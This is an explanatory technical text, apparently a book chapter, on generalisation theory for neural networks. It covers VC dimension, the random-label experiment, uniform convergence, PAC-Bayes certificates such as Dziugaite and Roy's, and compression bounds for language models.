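If each of Inception's parameters takes 32 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 52.8 million networks, and ln N is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 19.1, so the bound on the gap is about 1,900 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take 7.3 billion images.

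Much of this looseness comes from adding up the networks' probabilities of failure as if no two networks ever failed together. Two networks that differ only in the last binary digit of one weight give the same answer on almost every image, yet the sum counts both. It would be better to count only the different ways the networks can label a set of images.

### VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used such a count. With two possible labels, m images have 2^m labellings, and a class shatters the images if it contains a network that produces each one. The VC dimension is the largest m for which the class shatters some set of m images. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three. If a class has VC dimension d, the gap is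 at most of the order of √(d/n), so the bound is useful only when there are many more examples than d.

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) almost completely settled how large the VC dimension d can be for ReLU networks. With W weights and L layers, the largest possible d lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. For realistic networks, these two expressions differ only by a constant factor.

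The proof of the lower bound also shows why depth matters. Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects the weight for a given input, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the input's label. More layers can extract more digits, so each weight can store more labels.

WL·log₂ W is about 340 million for a network with 1.65 million weights in ten layers, leaving out the constant. With 32-bit weights, there are at most 2^(52.8 million) different networks. Shattering m images takes at least 2^m of them, so the VC dimension cannot exceed 52.8 million. Even a hundredth of that limit would be about ten times the number of CIFAR-10 training images.

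### No free lunch

A better formula would not help if it had to work for every possible distribution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short version of the reason, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A finite set of inputs can be labelled with k labels in many ways, some of which agree with the training data. Among the labellings that agree, each of the k labels occurs equally often at any given input outside the training data. Any prediction for that input is therefore right in exactly 1/k of these labellings.

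In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess that f(x) = x. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9.

Suppose a class of networks can produce every labelling of the images in CIFAR-10. Training can then reach zero error whatever the true labels are, so a bound that depends only on the class and the training error has the same value for every labelling. Under most labellings, the network will be wrong on about 90 per cent of unseen images, so the bound has to be about that high. A bound that holds for every distribution can be useful only if the class leaves out most labellings.

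If we leave them out, the class may no longer contain a good network. In the example, f(x) = x belongs to the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and its rival belongs to another family of 361. The union bound is the same for both families. It ensures that a function from either one will do about as well on new data as on the training data, but it gives no reason to expect either family to fit the data. Somebody has to choose the family, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience cannot fully justify the choice. Their counting argument also applies to a sequence of learning problems, so after any number of them, the next one could still be anything.

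### The random-label experiment

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested the hope that the networks people actually trained were a small, well-behaved part of the class. They replaced each CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, that is, without any device for discouraging overfitting. With the true labels, all three networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images.

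| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, small version | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet, small version | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Inception's generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The architecture, number of images and training program were the same. A bound that depends only on these three things must allow a gap of 90 points to hold for the random labels. For the network trained on true labels, it therefore allows an error rate of 90 per cent, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

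Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. Training also worked when the team replaced the photographs with random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fit 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task.

Rademacher complexity measures this ability directly. Suppose the networks output +1 or −1, and toss a coin for each of n images to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ. The complexity of the class H on these images is

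E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the coin tosses. It is 0 for a class with a single network and 1 for a class that can match any sequence of tosses. If the best network typically matches three quarters of the tosses, it is 0.5. The corresponding theorem limits the risk to the training error plus this complexity, plus a small term for an unlucky sample, so it gives no information when the complexity is near 1.

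Zhang and colleagues did not measure the complexity, but they expected it to be close to 1. This is reasonable because if we count five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as +1 and the other five as −1, random class labels become fair coin tosses, and a network that has learned all the labels has matched all the tosses.

Regularisation does not explain the difference either. Turning off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images lowered Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 89 to 86 per cent. With weight decay on, Inception still learned the random labels perfectly, although a small AlexNet did not. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of Inception's count.

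### Double descent

Another problem is that bounds from network size grow with the number of parameters, whereas larger networks often make fewer errors on new data. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again.

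Fitting a curve to 20 noisy points shows how this can happen. With 20 adjustable coefficients, exactly one curve of the given type passes through all the points, and it may swing wildly to reach them. With 200, infinitely many curves pass through them, and a training method biased toward small coefficients can find a fairly smooth one.

For linear regression, mathematicians can prove that a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) summarises results for the solution with the smallest coefficients among those that fit the data perfectly. This solution's error can be close to the best achievable, under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary. Roughly, the data must have many unimportant directions over which the effect of the noise can spread out.

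Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces double descent with a linear model on random features, so it is not unique to neural networks. He also shows that a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of x, fits simple data sensibly and can still fit pure noise. Double descent is a pattern in measured errors and does not itself provide an error bound, but it shows that the number of parameters cannot be the quantity that controls the error.

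### Norms, stability and kernels

In 1998, long before the random-label experiment, Peter Bartlett had proved bounds that depended on the size of the weights and not on their number. Later versions for ReLU networks also use the margin, which is the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the highest other score. Leaving out constants, logarithms, and factors for width and depth, they have the form

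R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B·P·D / (γ√n).

B is the length of the longest input vector. P is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. D measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. A bound based on these quantities looks promising because fitting random labels tends to require larger weights than fitting true ones.

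Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until each network classified 99 per cent of its training images with a margin of at least 10. Each doubling of the training set reduced the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60 per cent, because P and D grew faster than √n. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of images, but a theory is clearly flawed if it predicts that more data makes a network worse.

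Stability bounds depend on the training program. A program is uniformly stable with coefficient s if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most s. The classical theorem limits the gap to the order of (s + 1/n)·√(n·ln(1/δ)). *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improved this to √((s + 1/n)·ln(1/δ)). With 50,000 examples, s = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the old expression gives 174 per cent and the new one 12 per cent, leaving out constants.

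But someone still has to prove that s is small. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer bounded s for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in terms of the number of training steps. For neural networks, their bound is small only when training makes very few passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues, who included Hardt and Recht, point out that uniform stability does not depend on the labels. If many passes over CIFAR-10 were uniformly stable, the gap would have to be small with random labels too, but it was 90 points. Weaker definitions of stability take the labels into account, but they have been hard to use.

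The neural tangent kernel made it possible to analyze training exactly in extremely wide networks. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. This one measures how much a small change in the weights that alters the network's output for one image also alters its output for another. In a sufficiently wide network with suitable starting values, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays practically constant. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that such a network evolves like a classical kernel method, so classical kernel bounds apply. These bounds can depend on the labels, so they can give different values for true and random labels.

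A network with a constant kernel doesn't learn new features of the images, and learning features is a large part of what makes deep networks useful. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that strong bounds for wide two-layer networks rely on carefully chosen small learning rates or large batches. So the theorems are sound, but they don't apply to most of the networks people use.

### The case against uniform convergence

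The union bound, VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and norm bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means they show that training error and risk are close for every network in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, one obvious way to save this approach is to shrink the class to the networks that training returns on real data. But Nagarajan and Kolter give examples in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest possible class.

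Their simplest example is a classifier with no hidden layers. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, a few coordinates of signal that depend on the label, and D coordinates of random noise. The weights start at zero, and training sets them to the sum of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier then predicts the sign of the weighted sum of an input's coordinates.

On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to this sum. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32·√(n/D). If D is a thousand times n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the noise outweighs the signal for only about 4 inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the noise contributes an extra 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise.

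If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the signal still contributes 4y but the noise contributes −32y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed set is as likely as the original, because positive and negative noise are equally probable.

A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but those sets must be the same for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all training sets, the bound must hold for both the set and its reversal. Among these sets is one on which a classifier with almost no risk misclassifies every example. The bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between training error and risk, even though every classifier in the class has almost no risk.

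Nagarajan and Kolter find the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in a thousand dimensions. When they move each training point to the other sphere and change its label to match, the network gets all of the new points wrong, although its error on random test points is small and shrinks with more training data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple overall rule with many tiny irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make a uniform bound useless.

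Nagarajan and Kolter restrict their result to training without explicit regularisation and to bounds that, like those from existing techniques, limit the difference between risk and training error in both directions. The result doesn't contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about learnability in general, whereas the puzzle is why one training method works on one distribution. Nobody has shown that Inception on CIFAR-10 behaves as in the two-spheres example.

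In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but the bound applies only to the altered classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that strong bounds for compressed or deliberately randomised networks work in much the same way.

### Testing the measures

A measure that gives a useless bound might still help predict which of two networks will do better on new data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and computed over 40 such measures. Some were promising, and others failed surprisingly badly.

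Averages over many networks can hide consistent failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) examined each kind of change in the settings separately. They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the size of the training set, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction under at least one set of conditions.

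*Position* illustrates the fragility it criticises with the path norm, one of the better-regarded measures, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. For a network trained on small pictures of clothing, the path norm was about 100,000 with one training method and about 0.1 with another, and reducing the second method's learning rate sent it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed. Training methods do affect how well a network generalises, so a good measure should respond to them when the predictions change. But the paper proves that, for some networks, the weights can grow enormously while every prediction stays the same, so a measure that grows with them is tracking something irrelevant to generalisation.

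### What a tight bound has to assume

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no formula in a large family works, so within that family the failures can't be explained by nobody having found the right formula yet.

Suppose a class of networks can produce every two-way labelling of 100 pictures, and training on 50 of them returns a network h that labels those 50 correctly. The training program might always return h, and the true labels might happen to match h on all 100 pictures, in which case its risk over the 100 is zero. Or the other 50 labels might be unrelated to h, which would then get about half of them wrong, for a risk of 25 per cent over all 100. A formula that uses only the training data and h gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar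 and colleagues show that when the size of the training set is at most half the VC dimension, every such formula has errors of about this size for roughly half of all combinations of training program and distribution.

If a training program learns some distributions well, then under certain conditions no formula can estimate its risk accurately for all distributions, even if the formula uses a full description of the program. In one family of problems with eleven labels, any formula gets within 45 percentage points of the true risk at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

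These theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and Gastpar and colleagues say that reasonable people may not care whether a bound is tight everywhere. The theorems do not cover held-out tests, which use fresh data. For bounds that do without a held-out test, Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating either which distributions the bound is meant for or what it assumes about the training method.

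The first option can work for graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as a group of people and their friendships. A message-passing network repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In 2022, Sohir Maskey, Ron Levie, Yunseok Lee and Gitta Kutyniok bounded the generalisation gap for message-passing networks that sort whole graphs into classes. They assumed that each class has its own random process, which draws nodes from an underlying space and links them by a fixed rule.

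Under this assumption, the permitted gap shrinks with more training graphs and with larger ones. A large graph contains many random draws from the underlying process, so even a complicated network can generalise from a few graphs if they are big enough. The proof uses uniform convergence. The result is a success for error bounds, but it depends on the assumed process. Anyone applying it to actual friendships has to argue that they form in roughly that way.

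### Preferring some networks to others

Wilson draws a more optimistic conclusion from the whole episode. He argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because an old refinement of the union bound already covers the random-label experiment. Before seeing the data, give each network h a share P(h) of the total probability, and allow it the same share of δ. The bound becomes

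R(h) ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If all N networks get equal shares, the result is the ordinary union bound. With unequal shares, the class can be as large as we like, and only the network that training returns needs a large enough share.

A natural choice is to give larger shares to networks with shorter descriptions, so that a description of b bits gets a share of about 2^(−b). Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down. A network that has learned them all contains that information, so its description is almost certainly at least that long. Its bound is then at least 107 per cent, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description and so a much better bound.

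But it would have to be very short. A gap of 5 points on CIFAR-10 allows about 356 bits, or 45 bytes, and even a gap of 50 points allows only about 4,500 bytes. Inception's parameters take up 6.6 million bytes.

Ebtekar and colleagues object that a preference of this kind prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem, since a different way of describing networks would give short descriptions to different networks. They also favour short descriptions, but they measure length given all the information available before the data arrive. They prove that a predictor can beat the resulting ideal method only to the extent that it contains extra information about the data. No computer can run the ideal method, so the proof justifies the preference but does not supply an error rate. Wilson's bound, by contrast, is valid whatever the preference, and anyone can calculate it for a given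 network and check whether it is below 90 per cent.

### The terms of a bound from network size

A bound from network size limits the average error of every network in a class, including whichever one training returns. It assumes i.i.d. training data and needs no other labels. An outsider can check it from the architecture, the number of examples and the training error without seeing the trained parameters, but has to trust someone's report of the training error. For a network that can learn random labels, however, the bound is no better than the error rate of guessing.

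## A digit classifier with a proven error rate

A bound from network size spreads the permitted probability of failure evenly over every network that training could return. Spreading it unevenly can give a much tighter bound. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used an uneven spread to bound the error of a network with 471,000 parameters and random noise in its weights. They trained it on 55,000 pictures of handwritten digits and proved that it misclassifies at most 16.1 per cent of new ones. The bound is loose, since the network's error on test pictures was 3.4 per cent, but it is well below the 50 per cent error of guessing. Dziugaite and Roy knew of no earlier informative bound computed for a modern network with more parameters than training examples.

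### The Occam bound

Wilson's bound for the random-label experiment assigns every network h a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares form a prior, which the user fixes before seeing the data. Each network's margin includes the term ln(1/P(h)), so a smaller share means a wider margin. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the probability that at least one network exceeds its margin is at most δ.

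Theorists call this the Occam bound, because the usual prior favours networks with short descriptions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) assigns a network with a b-bit description a share of the prior equal to m(b)·2^(−b), where the numbers m(b) add up to 1 over all lengths. At most 2^b networks have descriptions of b bits, so together they get at most m(b), and the total cannot exceed 1. The choice of m hardly matters, because even equal weights for all lengths up to 2⁷² bits add only 72 bits to the description length.

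A description has to include every weight. At 32 bits per weight, the digit network needs 15 million bits, and the Occam bound then allows a gap of about 970 percentage points. But many of these weights could change considerably without changing any answer, so most of those bits are irrelevant to the error.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by applying to a distribution Q over weights. The classifier draws fresh weights from Q for every picture, so Q needs to be precise only about the weights that matter. David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger gave the version below in 2001.

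The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. Suppose the prior P gives equal probability to each of a million networks. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, as in the Occam bound. If Q spreads its probability evenly over a thousand of them, the divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.9.

The bound also uses a divergence between two error rates, q and p:

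kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

This is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. Let R̂(Q) be the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R(Q) their average risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n i.i.d. examples, every Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n+1)/δ) ) / n.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take one fixed network with risk R. The probability that it makes k errors, multiplied by e^(n·kl(k/n‖R)), equals the probability of exactly k errors for a network whose risk is k/n. That is at most 1. Since k can take n + 1 values, the expected value of e^(n·kl) over samples is at most n + 1.
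2. Average this over networks drawn from P. The result is still at most n + 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^(n·kl) under P is at most (n+1)/δ on the sample actually drawn.
4. For any quantity, the average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to n·kl and dividing by n gives the right-hand side above. Since kl is convex, its value at the average error rates is no larger than its average value.

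*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) calls the fourth step a change of measure. It holds for every Q at once, so a developer may use the training data to search for the Q with the lowest bound. The number of parameters does not appear in the argument.

### Why the prior has to come first

Step 2 works only if P is the same for every sample. A developer who chose P after seeing the data could center it on the trained weights, and the divergence would vanish.

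Dziugaite and Roy trained a similar network on random labels, and it misclassified 0.7 per cent of the training pictures and 50.8 per cent of the test pictures, which is no better than chance. If the prior were placed around the network's weights after training, with only a tiny amount of noise, the formula would wrongly give an error of at most 0.9 per cent. The bound is valid for any prior chosen in advance, though a poor prior will probably make the bound vacuous.

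### How Dziugaite and Roy computed the bound

The pictures came from MNIST, whose ten digits Dziugaite and Roy merged into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, because the standard bounds cover two-way choices. One of their experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons. They drew its starting weights at random and trained it by stochastic gradient descent for 20 passes over the data. This ordinary network misclassified 0.1 per cent of the training pictures and 1.8 per cent of the test pictures.

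They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution around its trained value, and these distributions together form Q. The prior P is also normal, with one variance λ for all weights, and is centred on the random weights from which training started. This centre is allowed because it does not depend on the data, and it is better than zero. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function, so 600 neurons have 600! equivalent orders. A prior centred on zero gives all these orders the same density, which can increase the divergence by up to ln(600!), or about 3,240. Training probably keeps most neurons near their starting values, so a prior centred on those values largely avoids the problem.

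If a weight starts at w₀, ends at w and has noise of variance s, it adds

½ · [ (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s) ]

to the divergence. This is zero for a weight that has not moved and has as much noise as the prior. More noise therefore lowers the penalty, but it also causes more mistakes on the training pictures.

Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent again to find the best compromise. At each of 200,000 steps, a program drew random noise, computed a smooth substitute for the error rate and adjusted the centres, the variances and λ to lower the bound. So that they could choose λ using the data, they restricted it to a list fixed in advance and divided δ among the entries. They then estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws of its weights. The estimate can fail with probability 0.01 and the bound with probability 0.025, so the result holds with 96.5 per cent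 confidence.

| Network and labels | Parameters | Divergence | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The figures for the first network are easy to reproduce approximately. With 55,000 examples, δ = 0.025 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the right-hand side of the bound is (5,000 + 14.6)/55,000 = 0.0912. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The training error is 2.8 per cent, and the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.0912 is 15.8 per cent.

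Halving the divergence to 2,500 nats would lower the bound to 10.8 per cent, and doubling the number of examples would have almost the same effect. With no divergence at all, the bound would be 3.2 per cent. A common simplification replaces kl(q‖p) with 2(p−q)², which is never larger, and would raise the bound from 15.8 to 24.2 per cent.

Five thousand nats are about 900 bytes, while the network's parameters take up 1.9 million bytes. In effect, only those 900 bytes had to come from the data, and the rest came from random numbers.

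### Certificates since 2017

Zhou and colleagues proved a bound for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, by compressing a network. They took MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, removed two thirds of its parameters and rounded the others to a short list of values, which reduced it from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes. Adding noise to the remaining weights saved the equivalent of another 102 kilobytes, because small changes to them have little effect on the network's output. The resulting bound on its error is 96.5 per cent, or 89 per cent with five guesses per image. The 96.5 per cent bound is better than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, but the compressed network's measured error was only about 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are far from tight and estimate that compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes would give a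 tight one.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, got much closer to the measured error by learning the prior. A prior may depend on data as long as it does not depend on the examples that go into the bound. They therefore trained an ordinary network on half of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, used its weights as the centre of the prior, and computed the bound on the other half. All 60,000 pictures helped to train Q. (A prior may even depend on the certifying examples if differential privacy limits how much, at the price of an extra term.)

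On the full ten-digit task, the bound for a convolutional network was 21.65 per cent with a random prior and 1.55 per cent with a learnt one, against a test error of 1.04 per cent. But the network at the centre of the learnt prior already had a test error of 1.04 per cent. The second round of training barely changed the distribution, and the divergence was only about 0.0001 nats per example. Almost all the learning therefore took place before the bound was used. The other 30,000 pictures served mainly as a test set, and the bound did not use them especially efficiently. If the first network's error on them was also 1.04 per cent, an ordinary test-set bound would have certified an error rate of at most about 1.2 per cent.

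In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression approach. According to *Bound to Disagree*, they train a network within a small subspace of its possible weights, round the result and use a universal prior, which favours models that a short computer program can produce. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound. Later work extended the method to language models.

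Some of the looseness in a PAC-Bayes bound comes from how the network's weights are scaled rather than from how well the classifier has learned. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged, but it can change the divergence enormously. Rouchouse and colleagues searched for the most favourable scaling of each network, which typically cut the divergence to a quarter and the bound to half, and made some vacuous bounds informative.

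### Bounding a network through a surrogate

All the certificates above apply to a noisy or compressed network. *Bound to Disagree* transfers them to the original network, f, with the help of a surrogate h that has a good bound of its own. The network f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + (probability that f and h disagree).

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh images but no labels. The table gives the results at 99 per cent confidence for an unmodified network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10.

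| How the surrogate got its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test on labelled pictures left out of its training | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Measured test error of the original network* | 0.5% | 5.8% |

For comparison, a bound from the size of the weights came out at about 300 million per cent on MNIST.

The bound is necessarily loose when the surrogate is less accurate than the original. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0 per cent, so it must disagree with the original on at least 9.1 per cent of pictures. The bound adds these two figures, so it is at least 24 per cent however much data is available. The best bounds in the table come from surrogates that someone tested on held-out labels. The experimenters measured the disagreement on about 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. If they had also used the labels of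 those pictures, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 7.4 per cent for the original network directly, assuming its usual error rate.

Surrogates are more useful when fresh inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. They can also show that a compressed version of a model can safely replace the original. *Bound to Disagree* does this for two language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative. With its weights rounded to 4 bits each, either model could have a bound of about 2 per cent on how often it disagrees with its original, so rounding can raise its error by at most that much.

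Göring and colleagues also use a surrogate, a vote among similar training examples, which needs no training of its own. With image features from DINOv2, a large pretrained network, they certify an error of 23.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 96.5 per cent for Zhou and colleagues. The bound applies to the vote, not to a network's own final layer, and is computed from roughly 10,000 held-out labelled pictures. Göring and colleagues also find that noise in the weights damages a network's final layer much more than the features below it, which may be one reason why bounds based on noisy weights have stayed loose.

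### Why not just hold out a test set?

A test set is a much better way to find the error rate than a PAC-Bayes bound. On Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 test pictures, the ordinary network had an error of 1.8 per cent. Adding half a percentage point for chance gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent for the network people would actually use. The PAC-Bayes bound is 16.1 per cent, and it applies to a noisier, less accurate network.

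The noisy network's error bound can be extended to a fixed classifier, but the bound becomes weaker. When most draws of the weights give the wrong answer for a picture, the noisy network is wrong about it at least half of the time. A majority vote over the draws therefore has at most twice the noisy network's error, which gives a bound of 32 per cent. This bound still doesn't apply to the original network. Dziugaite and Roy found that the original weights lay closer to the centre of the final distribution than any of 10,000 random draws, so the original network is probably not much worse than the average draw, but this has not been proven.

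PAC-Bayes bounds have not yet been shown to save labels, although the usual defence of them is that they let the developer train on every labelled example, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. Their tight certificates depend on keeping half of the examples away from the prior, and adding that half to the training then improves the network very little. With a random prior, all the examples count towards both training and the bound, but the bound is above 20 per cent. The bound is still convenient for choosing among training runs. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used it to compare more than 600 without setting aside data for that purpose, and runs with lower bounds tended to have lower test errors.

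The better defence of these bounds is that they may help to explain why large networks work. A test can show that a network does well on new pictures, but not why. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, using five times as many parameters raised the bound only from 16 to 22 per cent, whereas training on random labels multiplied the divergence by 39. So the divergence, unlike the number of parameters, distinguishes learning from memorising. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The more labels they randomised, the faster a network's training accuracy fell as they removed most of its weights. They also proved that a training method that overfits cannot, on average, produce very compressible networks, because its networks must contain information about the particular examples used to train them.

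Andrew Gordon Wilson used bounds of this kind in 2025 to argue that deep learning doesn't need a special theory. In his view, a soft preference for simple models among those that fit the data is enough to avoid overfitting, and the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds use that preference to bound the error rate. On this view, existing theory should lead us to expect double descent and the success of networks with far too many parameters.

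Wilson seems right that nothing here contradicts the old theory, but it is less clear whether the theory explains the success of deep learning. The 16 per cent bound holds because gradient descent ended in a large region of weights that nearly all work well. Dziugaite and Roy leave open why it ends up in such regions. With a learnt prior, the theory explains even less, because the bound accounts only for the little that happened after the prior was in place. The tightest MNIST certificate, for example, takes as given a network with 1 per cent error.

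### The terms of a PAC-Bayes certificate

A PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the average error of a classifier that draws new random weights for each input. It assumes that the data are i.i.d. and that the prior does not depend on the certifying examples, though special priors, such as differentially private ones, may do so. Dziugaite and Roy used 200,000 further training steps and 150,000 passes over the training data, and test error rose from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent. Anyone with the training data, the prior and the final distribution over weights can repeat the calculation, but they can't tell from it whether the developer chose the prior after seeing the certifying examples. To check this, an auditor would need separate evidence, such as a random seed the developer published before training.

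## Language models: error bounds from compression

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Compression bounds apply to it much as they do to an image classifier. The fewer bits it takes to describe the trained model, the smaller the gap the Occam bound allows between training error and risk. The first language-model bound to beat random guessing appeared in December 2023, for a model so heavily compressed that it wrote gibberish. Later bounds cover models that write well, but they limit a narrower kind of error.

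### Bits per token

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its score is the average loss in bits per token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so random guessing scores 15.62 bits, and any bound above that is vacuous.

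Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to this loss, because the loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the model gives the next token a probability of zero. The tokens of a text are also far from independent, since "York" is much more likely after "New" than after most other words. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, or about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a way around each problem. They limit the loss by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities p with random guessing:

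q(token) = (1 − α)·p(token) + α/V.

V is the vocabulary size, and α is a small number that the person computing the bound can choose. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

They restore independence by counting whole documents as the examples. Their dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens in roughly 8 million web documents. If the documents are i.i.d., the words within each one can depend on each other in any way. The Occam bound then applies, except that the number of examples, m, counts documents and the square root is multiplied by Δ, the range of the smoothed loss, which is about 18.8 bits here. To keep the permitted gap down to 1 bit, the model's description can be at most about 65,000 bits (8 kilobytes) long, whereas GPT-2's weights take up 500 megabytes.

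### Training a model that is easy to describe

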